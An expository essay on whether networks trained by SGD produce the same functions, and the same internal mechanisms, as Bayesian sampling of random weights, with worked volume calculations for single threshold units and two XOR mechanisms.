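# What function-level comparisons of SGD with Bayesian sampling reveal about a network's internal mechanism

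## Background: random weights, training and the functions they produce

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", using many adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and another adjustable number called a bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. The values of all the weights and biases determine the function from inputs to outputs.

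Engineers start with random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero (random initialisation), and then train the network on a set S of correctly labelled examples. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a random handful of examples, calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on them, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

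Another way to get a network that fits S is to draw random weights repeatedly until the network labels every training example correctly. This is far too slow to use in practice. Researchers at Oxford have compared the two procedures on small tasks, using an approximation for the slow one, and found that both produce the same functions with similar probabilities. They made the comparison because of the older puzzle of why trained networks work on new data at all.

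### Networks that could memorise and mostly do not

A network generalises when it correctly labels inputs outside its training set. Classical learning theory guarantees this for learners that can produce only a limited class of functions. If the class cannot fit arbitrary labels, but one of its functions fits the training data, the fit is probably not due to chance.

Neural networks can learn a wide range of functions, including ones that fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. One network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training set both times. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on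 the random ones, about what guessing would score. Fitting the random labels required no change to the training settings and took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent account of deep learning theory, says that the random-label experiments refute the idea that SGD can reach only a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that if the reachable class were small, networks trained on random labels would have made errors on the training set, but they did not. The same architecture and algorithm can therefore reach useless functions, but training on real data leads to different ones.

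In a task with two classes and 100 test images, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label those images. All of them are compatible with a perfect score on the training set, but nearly all are about as accurate as coin flips. Inductive bias is whatever tilts the outcome towards the few good ones. Having many parameters does not supply this bias. In Mingard's blog post *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, a polynomial with 51 coefficients fitted to five points from a slightly perturbed sine curve misses the curve badly, while a network with over 10,000 weights fitted to the same points produces a simple function fairly close to the curve.

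### Where the bias might come from

SGD itself may explain why trained networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models, SGD settles on a solution with small weights out of all those that fit, even with no explicit penalty on large weights. Other researchers have argued that the noise from training on random batches pushes the weights towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes do little harm, and that flat regions generalise better. But this noise does not seem to matter enough. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, point to experiments in which plain gradient descent, without random batches, came within a few percent of SGD. Networks trained by methods that use no gradients also generalise.

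Their own candidate is the parameter-function map M, which takes a full setting of the weights, θ, to the function f_θ that the network then computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and some functions may have enormously more settings than others. If the functions that generalise well are the ones with many settings, even a fairly blind search would tend to find them.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, turn this into quantities that one can compare. Let P_par(θ) be the distribution from which the initial weights come. The prior probability of a function is

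P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ,

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the probability of every weight setting that computes f. This is the volume of f. The word is a little loose, since the measure is P_par and not ordinary length times breadth, but the picture of a region in weight space is the right one.

Next comes the training set. The 0-1 likelihood P(S|f) is 1 if f gives every example in S its correct label, and 0 if it gets even one wrong. Bayes' rule then yields the posterior

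P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total volume of all functions that fit S. For a function that fits, this is simply its share of the surviving volume, and it equals the probability that the slow procedure of drawing and discarding ends with f. If one fitting function has a thousand times the prior of another, it has a thousand times the posterior as well.

For the trained network, let θ₀ be the starting weights and θ₁ the weights at which training stops. Then

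P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ₁) = f] P(θ₁|θ₀,S) P_par(θ₀) dθ₀ dθ₁.

Here P(θ₁|θ₀,S) describes what SGD does from a given start, including the effect of randomly chosen minibatches. The formula measures the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches f. The volume of f is the size of a different set, the weights that already produce f, and the definitions don't require the two sizes to agree. If they do agree, and the volumes of different functions are very unequal, then the map from weights to functions explains most of the inductive bias and SGD explains little.

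In their experiments, Mingard and colleagues identify a function f with the labels it gives to a fixed test set, typically of 100 inputs, because nobody can list a network's outputs on all possible images (its full function). Full functions that agree on those inputs count as the same test-set function.

### A network small enough to calculate

For a single unit with two inputs, all of this can be calculated in exact fractions. The inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 when xa + yb + z > 0 and 0 otherwise. The weights x and y and the bias z are drawn uniformly from the cube in which each lies between −1 and 1. The size of the cube doesn't matter, because multiplying all three numbers by the same positive constant leaves the function unchanged. A reader called drocta worked out the conditions for each function, and three of the volumes, in the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard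 on Neural Networks*, a blog post about the Oxford papers.

AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The unit computes it when x + z < 0, y + z < 0 and x + y + z > 0. Subtracting the first inequality from the third gives y > 0, and subtracting the second gives x > 0, so z must be negative. If c = −z, then c lies between 0 and 1, and the conditions become x < c, y < c and x + y > c. For a given c, the points (x, y) that meet these conditions form a triangle, which is half of a square of side c and has area c²/2. Integrating this area over c from 0 to 1 gives a volume of 1/6. The cube has volume 8, so AND has probability 1/48.

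The same kind of integral gives the rest:

| Function | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| constant 0 | z < 0, x + z < 0, y + z < 0, x + y + z < 0 | 13/48 |
| a AND b | x + z < 0, y + z < 0, x + y + z > 0 | 1/48 |
| a OR b | z < 0, x + z > 0, y + z > 0 | 2/48 |
| a and not b | z < 0, x + z > 0, x + y + z < 0 | 2/48 |
| a alone | z < 0, x + z > 0, y + z < 0, x + y + z > 0 | 2/48 |

By symmetry, "b and not a" and "b alone" also get 2/48 each. Reversing the sign of all three numbers reverses every output, so each function has the same volume as its negation, and constant 1 also gets 13/48. Together, these functions fill the whole cube. XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, gets no volume because no single unit can compute it.

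The constant functions surprised drocta because together they fill more than half the cube, even though each needs four inequalities, the most any function can need. As drocta guessed, the likely reason is that when a function needs fewer inequalities, those inequalities are strict enough to imply the missing one.

If the data S contains two examples, input (0,0) with label 0 and input (1,1) with label 1, the functions that fit are AND, OR, "a alone" and "b alone". Their total volume is 7/48, so the posterior is 1/7 for AND and 2/7 for each of the others.

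Suppose training starts at a random point in the same cube and stops as soon as both labels are right. The 7/48 of starting points that already fit do not move. The other 41/48 do, and where they end up depends on the loss, the step size and the geometry. P_SGD for AND is therefore 1/48 plus the part of that 41/48 that ends in the AND region. It matches the posterior only if exactly one seventh of the moving points end there, and the volumes do not determine whether they do.

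Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic for why it might happen, at least approximately, in larger networks. When volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, a huge region is hard for any search to miss. Here the volumes of the fitting functions differ by only a factor of two, so the heuristic doesn't apply.

The fractions also depend on drawing the weights from a cube. If the weights came from a bell curve with equal spread in each direction, AND would get about 1.5% instead of 2.1%. A volume always depends on how the weights are drawn, although Valle Pérez and colleagues found that for a larger ReLU network, the choice of distribution made very little difference to the overall spread of probabilities.

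### Simplicity bias, and simplicity in what sense

That larger network had seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven binary inputs allow 128 different input patterns and hence 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38, almost all of which the network could express. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted. A few functions turned up constantly and most never did. All the frequent ones were simple, in the sense that their 128 outputs, written as a string, had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure of how much repetition a compression program could exploit. This is the simplicity-bias claim, and it comes with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

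P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces f) and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound does not prove that a bias exists. It says which way the bias must go if there is one.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves such a bias for a special case. If a single unit has n binary inputs and no bias term, and its weights are drawn from any distribution that is symmetric under sign changes, then the number of input patterns for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. Only one function never outputs 1, so it has probability 2^−n, while the n functions that output 1 for exactly one pattern have that same probability divided among them. Few functions output almost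 all 0s or almost all 1s, so each of them is relatively probable. Adding ReLU layers strengthens the effect, provably so for infinitely wide networks.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the bias towards simple functions to test whether it matters for generalisation. In networks with tanh units instead of ReLU, a wider spread of initial weights weakens this bias. They trained such networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 patterns and tested them on the rest. With the weaker bias, errors on simple target functions rose markedly. This shows that being able to fit the data is not enough for good generalisation, but the experiment alone cannot separate the two candidate explanations, because a wider spread also changes where SGD starts.

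Whether Kolmogorov complexity is the right measure is in dispute. One commenter on the *Parsing Chris Mingard* post called the Kolmogorov description extremely misleading, because the measures actually used detect only some ways of compressing a function. Mingard agreed that it is not the best measure and said it was used only because of the bound. He also agreed that large volume implies simplicity but not the reverse. For example, copying the input to the output takes a very short program but occupies little of weight space. The objection seems right, and it rules out reading the results as "random networks sample short programs". Sterkenburg and colleagues go further. They point out that how simple a single function is depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that ties such simplicity to good generalisation. The Oxford papers acknowledge part of this, since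 their explanation requires real data to be simple in the same sense as the functions that networks favour.

Lempel-Ziv complexity depends only on a network's string of outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score however differently they work. The integrals for P(f), P_B(f|S) and P_SGD(f|S) likewise pool every weight setting that yields f. This hardly matters for a single unit, which computes only one weighted sum, but a network with hidden layers can arrive at the same labels through different intermediate steps. Finding that SGD and random sampling produce the same functions with the same probabilities therefore leaves open whether they also produce the same algorithms for computing those functions.

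## What the sampling experiments measured

Estimating a separate probability for each function requires fitting a very large number of networks, so researchers can compare SGD with random sampling only on easy tasks. In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, labeled 0 if the digit is even and 1 if it is odd. The network has two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The training set S contains 10,000 images, and the test set another 100.

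### How the experiment counts functions

To estimate P_SGD(f|S), the researchers drew random starting weights and ran SGD until the first epoch (pass through the training set) at which the network labelled all 10,000 training images correctly. They discarded any run that never reached this point. They then applied the network to the 100 test images and recorded its labels as a string of zeros and ones. After a million runs, the estimate of P_SGD(f|S) is the fraction of runs that produced the string f. They used the true labels of the test images only afterwards, to count each function's errors.

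To estimate P_B(f|S), the researchers used a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) instead of slowly drawing and discarding random networks. As the hidden layers of a random network become wider, its outputs on any fixed set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines the correlation between the outputs for any two images. Once the training outputs are fixed, standard formulas give the distribution of the test outputs. The researchers drew a million sets of test outputs from this distribution and converted each set to a binary string, with 1 for each positive output and 0 for the rest. This step uses no finite network, so there are no hidden units to inspect.

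The computed probabilities also differ slightly from P_B as defined by the 0-1 likelihood. The formulas treat the labels as numerical targets, −1 and 1, which the outputs must approach closely. They also give the biases a small random spread, while the biases in the trained networks started at zero. Neither difference is likely to matter much. In a small system where the researchers could also sample real networks, the probabilities from these formulas correlated reasonably well with the exact ones.

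### The match on MNIST

Each procedure repeatedly produced the same strings, and these were largely the same for both. If all 2^100 possible strings were equally probable, a million runs would almost certainly produce a million different strings. The two samples have 913 functions in common, which account for 97.70% of P_SGD and 99.96% of P_B. A few tens of functions make up 90% of each distribution. Mingard (2025) also reports in his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, that a single function with one error makes up about half of each. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

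For most of the common functions, P_SGD and P_B are within a factor of ten of each other. That is close on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude, but SGD could still have a bias of its own. Mingard describes the deviation as an approximate power law, in which log P_SGD is proportional to a × log P_B and a is usually 1 or slightly more. If a were 1.2, a function with a P_B of 10^−5 would have a P_SGD of about 10^−6, and SGD would find common functions even more often relative to rare ones than Bayesian sampling does.

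The experiment covers only the most probable functions, since a function with a probability far below one in a million will probably not appear in a million runs. To cover less probable ones, Mingard and colleagues took functions with every number of test errors from 0 to 100 and calculated an approximate P_B for each. P_B fell roughly exponentially as errors increased. The fall has to be steep for low-error functions to dominate, because more than half of the 2^100 functions make between 47 and 53 errors and only about 10^−23 percent make three or fewer. This method can't measure P_SGD for high-error functions, so the researchers say they can only conjecture that it follows the same curve.

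### Why a hundred images, and what they add up to

Counting works only if the same strings recur. Suppose a function has probability 10^−4 on 100 images, and so turns up about once in 10,000 runs. If the researchers add another 100 images of similar difficulty, the corresponding function on all 200 has probability of about 10^−4 × 10^−4 = 10^−8, and turns up about once in 100 million runs. Doubling the test set therefore roughly squares the number of runs needed.

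Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that errors on different images are independent, and the researchers tested this. For each test image i, they measured the error rate p_i, the fraction of runs that gave it the wrong label. If errors are independent, a function that is wrong on exactly the images in a set A has probability

P(f) = ∏_{i in A} p_i × ∏_{i not in A} (1 − p_i).

These products were close to the measured frequencies of the functions common enough to check, for both SGD and the Gaussian process. Error rates vary by many orders of magnitude across images, so a few hard images cause most of the errors. SGD and the Gaussian process have fairly similar error rates on those images.

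This makes the figure of 913 functions less impressive. If the errors are independent, the probabilities of all the functions follow from 100 error rates, most of them close to zero, and agreement on the few large rates produces most of the agreement on functions. For example, the most common function makes one error, on some image i. By the formula, it is p_i / (1 − p_i) times as probable as the function with no errors, so it can be more common only if p_i is above one half. Most runs under both procedures therefore mislabel that image, perhaps only because the digit is badly written.

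The researchers ran the same comparison with the neural tangent kernel, a formula that approximates gradient descent with very small steps in an infinitely wide network, and found weaker agreement. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and Bayesian sampling. Yet the functions it produced in ten million samples account for only 65.8% of P_SGD and 77.5% of P_B. Two methods can thus have almost the same accuracy but distribute their errors differently, which can be seen by comparing function counts but not by comparing accuracies.

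### Other tasks and optimisers

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), IMDb film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, and a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. Besides fully connected networks, they used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, and an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. P_B and the trained networks' probabilities correlated in every case. For one convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, both procedures produced the same function more than 99% of the time.

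Many of these comparisons used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, for which the Gaussian process has no exact formula. The researchers used an approximation, expectation propagation, which made the probabilities too small, so they multiplied them all by a constant to make them add up to 1. The constant was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and about 115,000 for the LSTM. This cannot create a correlation, because it multiplies every function's probability by the same factor. But it means that these comparisons test only how probable functions are relative to one another.

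Where the researchers could sample from both distributions directly, they reported how much of each the shared functions cover:

| Task and optimiser | Test inputs | Share of P_B | Share of the trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 100 | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| IMDb reviews, LSTM, Adadelta | 50 | 54.1% | 77.0% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 50 | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| MNIST with 20% random labels, SGD | 50 | 99.3% | 24.3% |

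The low figures for the film reviews may be due to the small samples (2,200 trained networks and 26,000 draws from the Gaussian process). On the ionosphere data, the Gaussian process produced nearly everything that training produced, but more than half of its probability went to functions that training never produced.

Adam, Adadelta, RMSprop and Adagrad are variants of SGD that adjust the step size during training. The researchers tested all four on MNIST with cross-entropy loss and the same batch size. The results for each correlated with P_B, but average errors ranged from 1.02% for RMSprop to 2.63% for Adagrad. P_B is the same for all four, so that difference must come from the optimiser. The researchers call such differences second-order effects, which matter for tuning a network but do not explain why it generalises at all. That description is reasonable when the alternative to be ruled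 out is an error of 50%, but by any other standard the effect is substantial, since switching from Adagrad to RMSprop cuts the average error by more than half.

### Volumes and basins of attraction

Mingard and colleagues explain the match with the heuristic that a search can hardly miss a huge region. A region's shape and the slopes around it also affect where training ends, but they probably change the size of its basin of attraction by much less than the many orders of magnitude by which volumes differ. Basin sizes should then roughly follow volumes on a logarithmic scale.

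"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" uses an analogy with RNA evolution to support the heuristic that SGD is more likely to find functions that occupy larger regions of parameter space. RNA molecules fold into different shapes depending on their sequence. Some shapes result from vastly more sequences than others, and in models of evolution, the probability of reaching a shape is roughly proportional to the share of random sequences that fold into it. Natural RNA shows a similar pattern. The analogy suits SGD better than the usual ones from physics, which assume that a system has had time to settle into equilibrium, because these training runs stop at the first solution. It makes the heuristic plausible but does not prove it, since a large region could still be hard to reach from most starting points.

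If the heuristic is right, the match should get worse when volumes differ less. To test this, the researchers gave random labels to 20% of the training images, which flattens the posterior. On the same 50 test images, the average error rose from 3.22% to 5.80% for the Gaussian process and from 2.64% to 13.4% for SGD. SGD still reached nearly all the functions with a high P_B (last row of the table), but about three quarters of its runs ended in functions that never appeared in the Gaussian process sample.

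The amount of training data has a similar effect. With only 1,000 training images, the functions in the Gaussian process sample covered about 40% of what the optimiser Adagrad produced, and the match improved as the training set grew. Both results fit the heuristic but do not rule out other explanations. For example, noisy labels also lengthen training, which gives SGD more time to move away from its starting point. The close match on clean MNIST depends on having enough clean data for a few functions to dominate, so it is not a general property of SGD.

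### Sampling real networks

A Gaussian process represents an infinitely wide network, so in an appendix Mingard and colleagues checked a finite one by sampling the small network with seven binary inputs. They chose a target function, used 32 of the 128 input patterns as training data, drew ten billion random weight settings and kept those that fit the training data. Here a function is the network's output on all 128 patterns, not just on a test set. The functions' probabilities under SGD correlated with their probabilities under sampling and were similar in size. With cross-entropy loss, SGD made the most likely functions about twice as probable as they were under sampling.

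This is the paper's most direct test, but an easy one, because the target had to be a function that random networks produce fairly often. Otherwise, too few of the draws would have fitted. Both procedures produced networks with hidden layers, but the researchers compared only the outputs.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, moved to images by using very small training sets. They found that, with few training examples, several optimisers that use no gradients reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. One of these, guess and check, is the slow procedure itself, and it draws every weight at random between −1 and 1. When the loss was corrected for the size of the weights, guess-and-check and SGD networks with similar losses had similar test errors. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of generalisation and SGD a secondary one.

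Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that similarity to the starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 networks that fit 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. All the networks were LeNets, a small convolutional design. With starting weights between −1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed at about 83%.

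The reason is that large weights produce large outputs. Once all the labels are right, the loss and its gradients are already close to zero, so SGD practically stops, leaving the boundary between the two classes close to some of the training images. With smaller weights, SGD keeps moving that boundary away from them. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number leaves this network's labels unchanged, as with the single unit. The scale therefore affects P_SGD but not P_B, so any match between the two depends on the scale the experimenter chose.

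Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, and this further training almost always improved test accuracy. Making the networks wider helped SGD but made little difference to guess and check, while adding layers tended to hurt both. They attribute the effect of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why these results seem to contradict the Oxford ones. Peleg and Hein used at most a few dozen training images and trained for 60 epochs. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 images and usually stopped as soon as the network fit them. When they did continue for 64 more epochs, the average error with Adam fell only from 2.20% to 1.73%, so the length of training is probably not the main cause. The size of the training set is more likely, because the match was already much looser at 1,000 images.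 If so, SGD adds a good deal when the data leave many functions about equally probable, and less otherwise. Nobody has tested this by guess and check at 10,000 images, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Both of these guess-and-check comparisons measured only the networks' input-output functions. Peleg and Hein estimated the distance from the class boundary to the nearest training image, which gives more information about the function than a list of test labels does. But two networks with different hidden layers could have exactly the same boundary.

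### Why random networks that fit can generalise

Theorists have also found a reason why guess and check should work. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo and colleagues, 2024) proved that a typical random network that fits the data generalises well if some much narrower network could have produced the labels. Its main results require weights limited to a set of allowed values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended the finding to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights.

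The core of the argument is a comparison between the volume of good networks, which compute the correct function, and the volume of bad networks that still fit the training data. Suppose a small network with d layers of w units computes the correct function, and the sampled network has D layers of W units. One can build the small network into the large one by setting aside w units in each layer and making the weights into them from all other units nearly zero. This restricts about wW weights in each layer, or wWD in total. If each restriction keeps a fraction 1/q of the possible values, the good networks make up at least about q^(−wWD) of the total volume. A bad network, one that errs on a fraction ε of inputs, gets n random training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). The good networks therefore take up more volume than the bad ones that fit once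 εn is larger than wWD log q.

With continuous weights, small deviations can grow from layer to layer, so deeper networks need tighter restrictions. This adds a factor of d, making the error of a random fitting network at most about wdWD/n, apart from constants and logarithms. For a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, even a small network with a single layer of five units gives wdWD = 10,240, which is more than the 10,000 training images in the MNIST experiment. The theorem therefore offers a reason for good generalisation, but its error bound is too loose to be useful in that case.

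Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt some of the training labels. Random networks that fit the corrupted labels can still be right on most new inputs. To prove this, they add to the small network a device that memorises the corrupted examples, each with a narrow spike in the output. They stress that the device is only a tool for the proof and that they do not expect the sampled network to contain it. The theorem therefore bounds the error of a random network that fits the labels, but does not identify how that network computes its outputs.

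The proofs do not cover SGD, which may do better or worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) directly compares guess and check with gradient descent and proves that guess and check generalises worse in some cases.

### Monte Carlo sampling of larger networks

Guess and check rejects nearly all of its draws. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids this by moving through weight space like a ball that rolls over a landscape and gets random kicks. If it runs long enough, it visits regions in proportion to their posterior probability. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) applied it to networks trained on CIFAR10 and IMDb reviews and averaged the sampled networks' predictions. On standard test data, these averages were more accurate than networks trained with ordinary SGD, but they were less accurate on inputs unlike the training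 data, such as corrupted images.

The second finding would suggest that SGD improves on Bayesian sampling only if the sampler had covered the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked this by running several independent chains and computing a statistic that is close to 1 when each chain varies about as much as all the chains pooled together. For the predictions, the statistic was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR10 and 98% on IMDb. It was also small for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains had settled in different parts of weight space.

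This matters because volume is a property of weight space. Chains that agree on predictions may still spend too much time in small regions and too little in large ones, and one would expect the small regions to contain functions that generalise badly. But some failures to mix are harmless. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function, so a chain loses nothing by never making the swap. The weight statistics alone are not enough to tell which kind of failure occurred. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) still calls efficient exploration of such many-peaked posteriors a major challenge for a related family of samplers.

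The check on the weights examined something inside the networks, but only to judge the sampler. Knowing whether a weight has the same spread in two chains does not tell us what the hidden units compute.

### The Oxford group's later results

In his thesis, Mingard repeated the original comparison on harder data, using a convolutional network trained on a two-class version of CIFAR10 and the corresponding Gaussian process. Overall, the two were about equally accurate, at 83.9% for the Gaussian process and 85.3% for the trained network (the thesis labels these as errors, but they must be accuracies, since guessing would get only half the images wrong). The probabilities of individual functions and the error rates on individual images matched less well than on MNIST. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, while the trained network misclassified them about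 5% of the time.

Mingard takes this as a sign that training produced features that the random network lacks. He also says the earlier match holds only if all the weights outside the last layer stay close to their starting values. The CIFAR10 comparison measures only outputs, so the conclusion about features is indirect.

A second experiment in the thesis shows why a mismatch in outputs can occur without new features. Mingard trained networks with five layers of tanh units on MNIST from starting weights with different spreads. With the widest spread, the average error was 9.81% after training with Adam and 41.0% for single draws from the Gaussian process. But a majority vote over many draws would have had an error of about 10%. Each draw consists of a useful signal and a lot of noise, and training seems to remove most of the noise, so a single trained network behaves like the average of the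 draws. The same effect could explain part of SGD's advantage in other comparisons, although Peleg and Hein did not test for it.

One line of this work does examine the inside of the network. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks with discrete weights. These networks correspond one to one to logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, which join AND-clauses with OR, as in "(a AND NOT b) OR (c AND d)". Anyone with the weights can therefore read off the formula the network uses. The researchers trained these networks with a Monte Carlo algorithm and could follow interpretable features as they formed.

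In the thesis's experiments, networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, very closely matched the Bayesian posterior, with each function that fit the data about as probable as its volume implies. With weight decay, the solutions moved towards small weights, which in these networks correspond to short formulas, and away from the region that holds most of the volume. This shift greatly improved generalisation on parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s among certain inputs is odd. Mingard leaves open whether similar claims hold for ordinary SGD-trained networks with continuous weights.

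## What a mechanism is, and how many can compute one function

A mechanism is the internal algorithm a network uses to compute its outputs. It consists of the intermediate quantities the network calculates and the way it combines them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for these algorithms in a trained network's weights and activations (the outputs of its hidden units). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, an explanation must cover both the information present in each layer and how the network transforms and combines it from layer to layer. Most researchers now describe this with a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that produces the behaviour of interest. In the 1990s, some researchers instead sorted a text-processing network's hidden states into a few groups and described the network as a machine that moves from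 one group to another with each symbol.

### What counts as the same mechanism

Two networks that compute the same function can be more or less similar internally. The strictest standard of similarity is identical weights, which training runs from different random initializations almost never produce.

A more reasonable standard is equal weights up to relabelling of hidden units. Since swapping hidden units leaves the function unchanged, a layer of 1,024 units has 1,024! equivalent orders, a number with more than 2,600 digits. With ReLU units, multiplying a unit's bias and incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged.

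Researchers also compare hidden representations, the activations a layer produces for each input. Since the order and scale of the units are arbitrary, they usually compare how each layer arranges a set of inputs, for instance by calculating how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. Two layers have equal representations in this sense if each pair's similarity is the same in both layers, even if no unit in one network matches a unit in the other.

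From here on, "mechanism" means the algorithm. Two networks have the same mechanism if they compute the same intermediate quantities and combine them in the same way, even if different units carry those quantities. Defining mechanisms by weights would trivially give every function countless mechanisms. To predict how a network will behave after losing a part, or to tell which parts another task could reuse, one needs to know the algorithm. Representations are easier to measure and provide evidence about the algorithm, but they can differ when the algorithm is the same.

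The disadvantage of this choice is that nobody has a precise general definition of "same algorithm". *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* places it between "same program" and "same function": quicksort and mergesort both sort a list, but everyone counts them as different algorithms. On that account, where to draw the line is subjective. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) goes further and argues that no single way of grouping programs captures the intuitive notion. Any claim about how probable a mechanism is therefore needs a stated level of detail. For small networks built from logic gates, a natural level is which gate each unit computes.

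### Two ways to compute XOR

A network small enough to work out by hand can compute the same function by different algorithms. It has two inputs, a and b, two hidden units and one output unit. The hidden and output units are threshold units like the one analysed earlier, and each outputs 0 or 1. A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, but this network can. It can do so in exactly two ways, if we ignore the order of the hidden units and treat a gate and its negation as the same quantity.

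There are only two because the output unit can compute only certain functions of the hidden units. It cannot be constant or depend on only one hidden unit, because then a single unit would be computing XOR. That leaves AND-type gates, which require two conditions to hold, and OR-type gates, which require at least one of two. Each condition is that a particular hidden unit is on, or that it is off.

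With an AND-type output, both conditions must hold on (0,1) and (1,0), and they must not both hold on any other input. Neither condition can hold on those two inputs alone, since it would then be XOR. So one must also hold on (1,1), which makes it OR, and the other must also hold on (0,0), which makes it NAND, the negation of AND. This is mechanism A, "at least one input is on, but not both". With an OR-type output, neither condition may hold on (0,0) or (1,1), so one must hold only on (1,0) and the other only on (0,1). This is mechanism B, "a without b, or b without a".

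| Input (a, b) | A: OR unit, AND unit | B: "a not b" unit, "b not a" unit | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The outputs agree on all four possible inputs, so even the full function cannot distinguish the two mechanisms. Yet the hidden layers keep different information. A's hidden layer records how many inputs are on but not which one, since (0,1) and (1,0) give the same activations. B's records which input is on alone, but it gives the same activations for "both off" and "both on". A second output unit could therefore compute AND from A's hidden layer but not from B's. The networks also fail differently. If the AND unit in A gets stuck at 0, the network is wrong only on (1,1), whereas a hidden unit stuck at 0 in B causes a mistake on (0,1) or (1,0).

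We can find how often random sampling produces each mechanism by drawing every weight and bias uniformly between −1 and 1. The three units are independent, so the volume of an arrangement is the product of three single-unit volumes. A unit's volume is 1/48 for AND or NAND and 2/48 for every other gate the network needs. In the table, "first" and "second" refer to the hidden units in the order listed, and NOR is the negation of OR.

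| Mechanism | Hidden units | Output unit | Volume × 48³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | OR, AND | first and not second | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| A | OR, NAND | first and second | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
| A | NOR, AND | neither | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| A | NOR, NAND | second and not first | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| B | "a not b", "b not a" | first or second | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| B | "a not b", negated "b not a" | first or not second | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
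| B | negated "a not b", "b not a" | second or not first | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| B | both negated | not both | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |

The rows add up to 14 for A and 28 for B. Each arrangement can have its hidden units in either order, so the volumes are 28/48³ and 56/48³. About one random network in 1,300 computes XOR. P(m|f,S), the probability of mechanism m among networks that fit S and compute f, is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The output unit contributes the same total to both, so B is more common only because A needs an AND or NAND in its hidden layer, and these have half the volume of the other gates.

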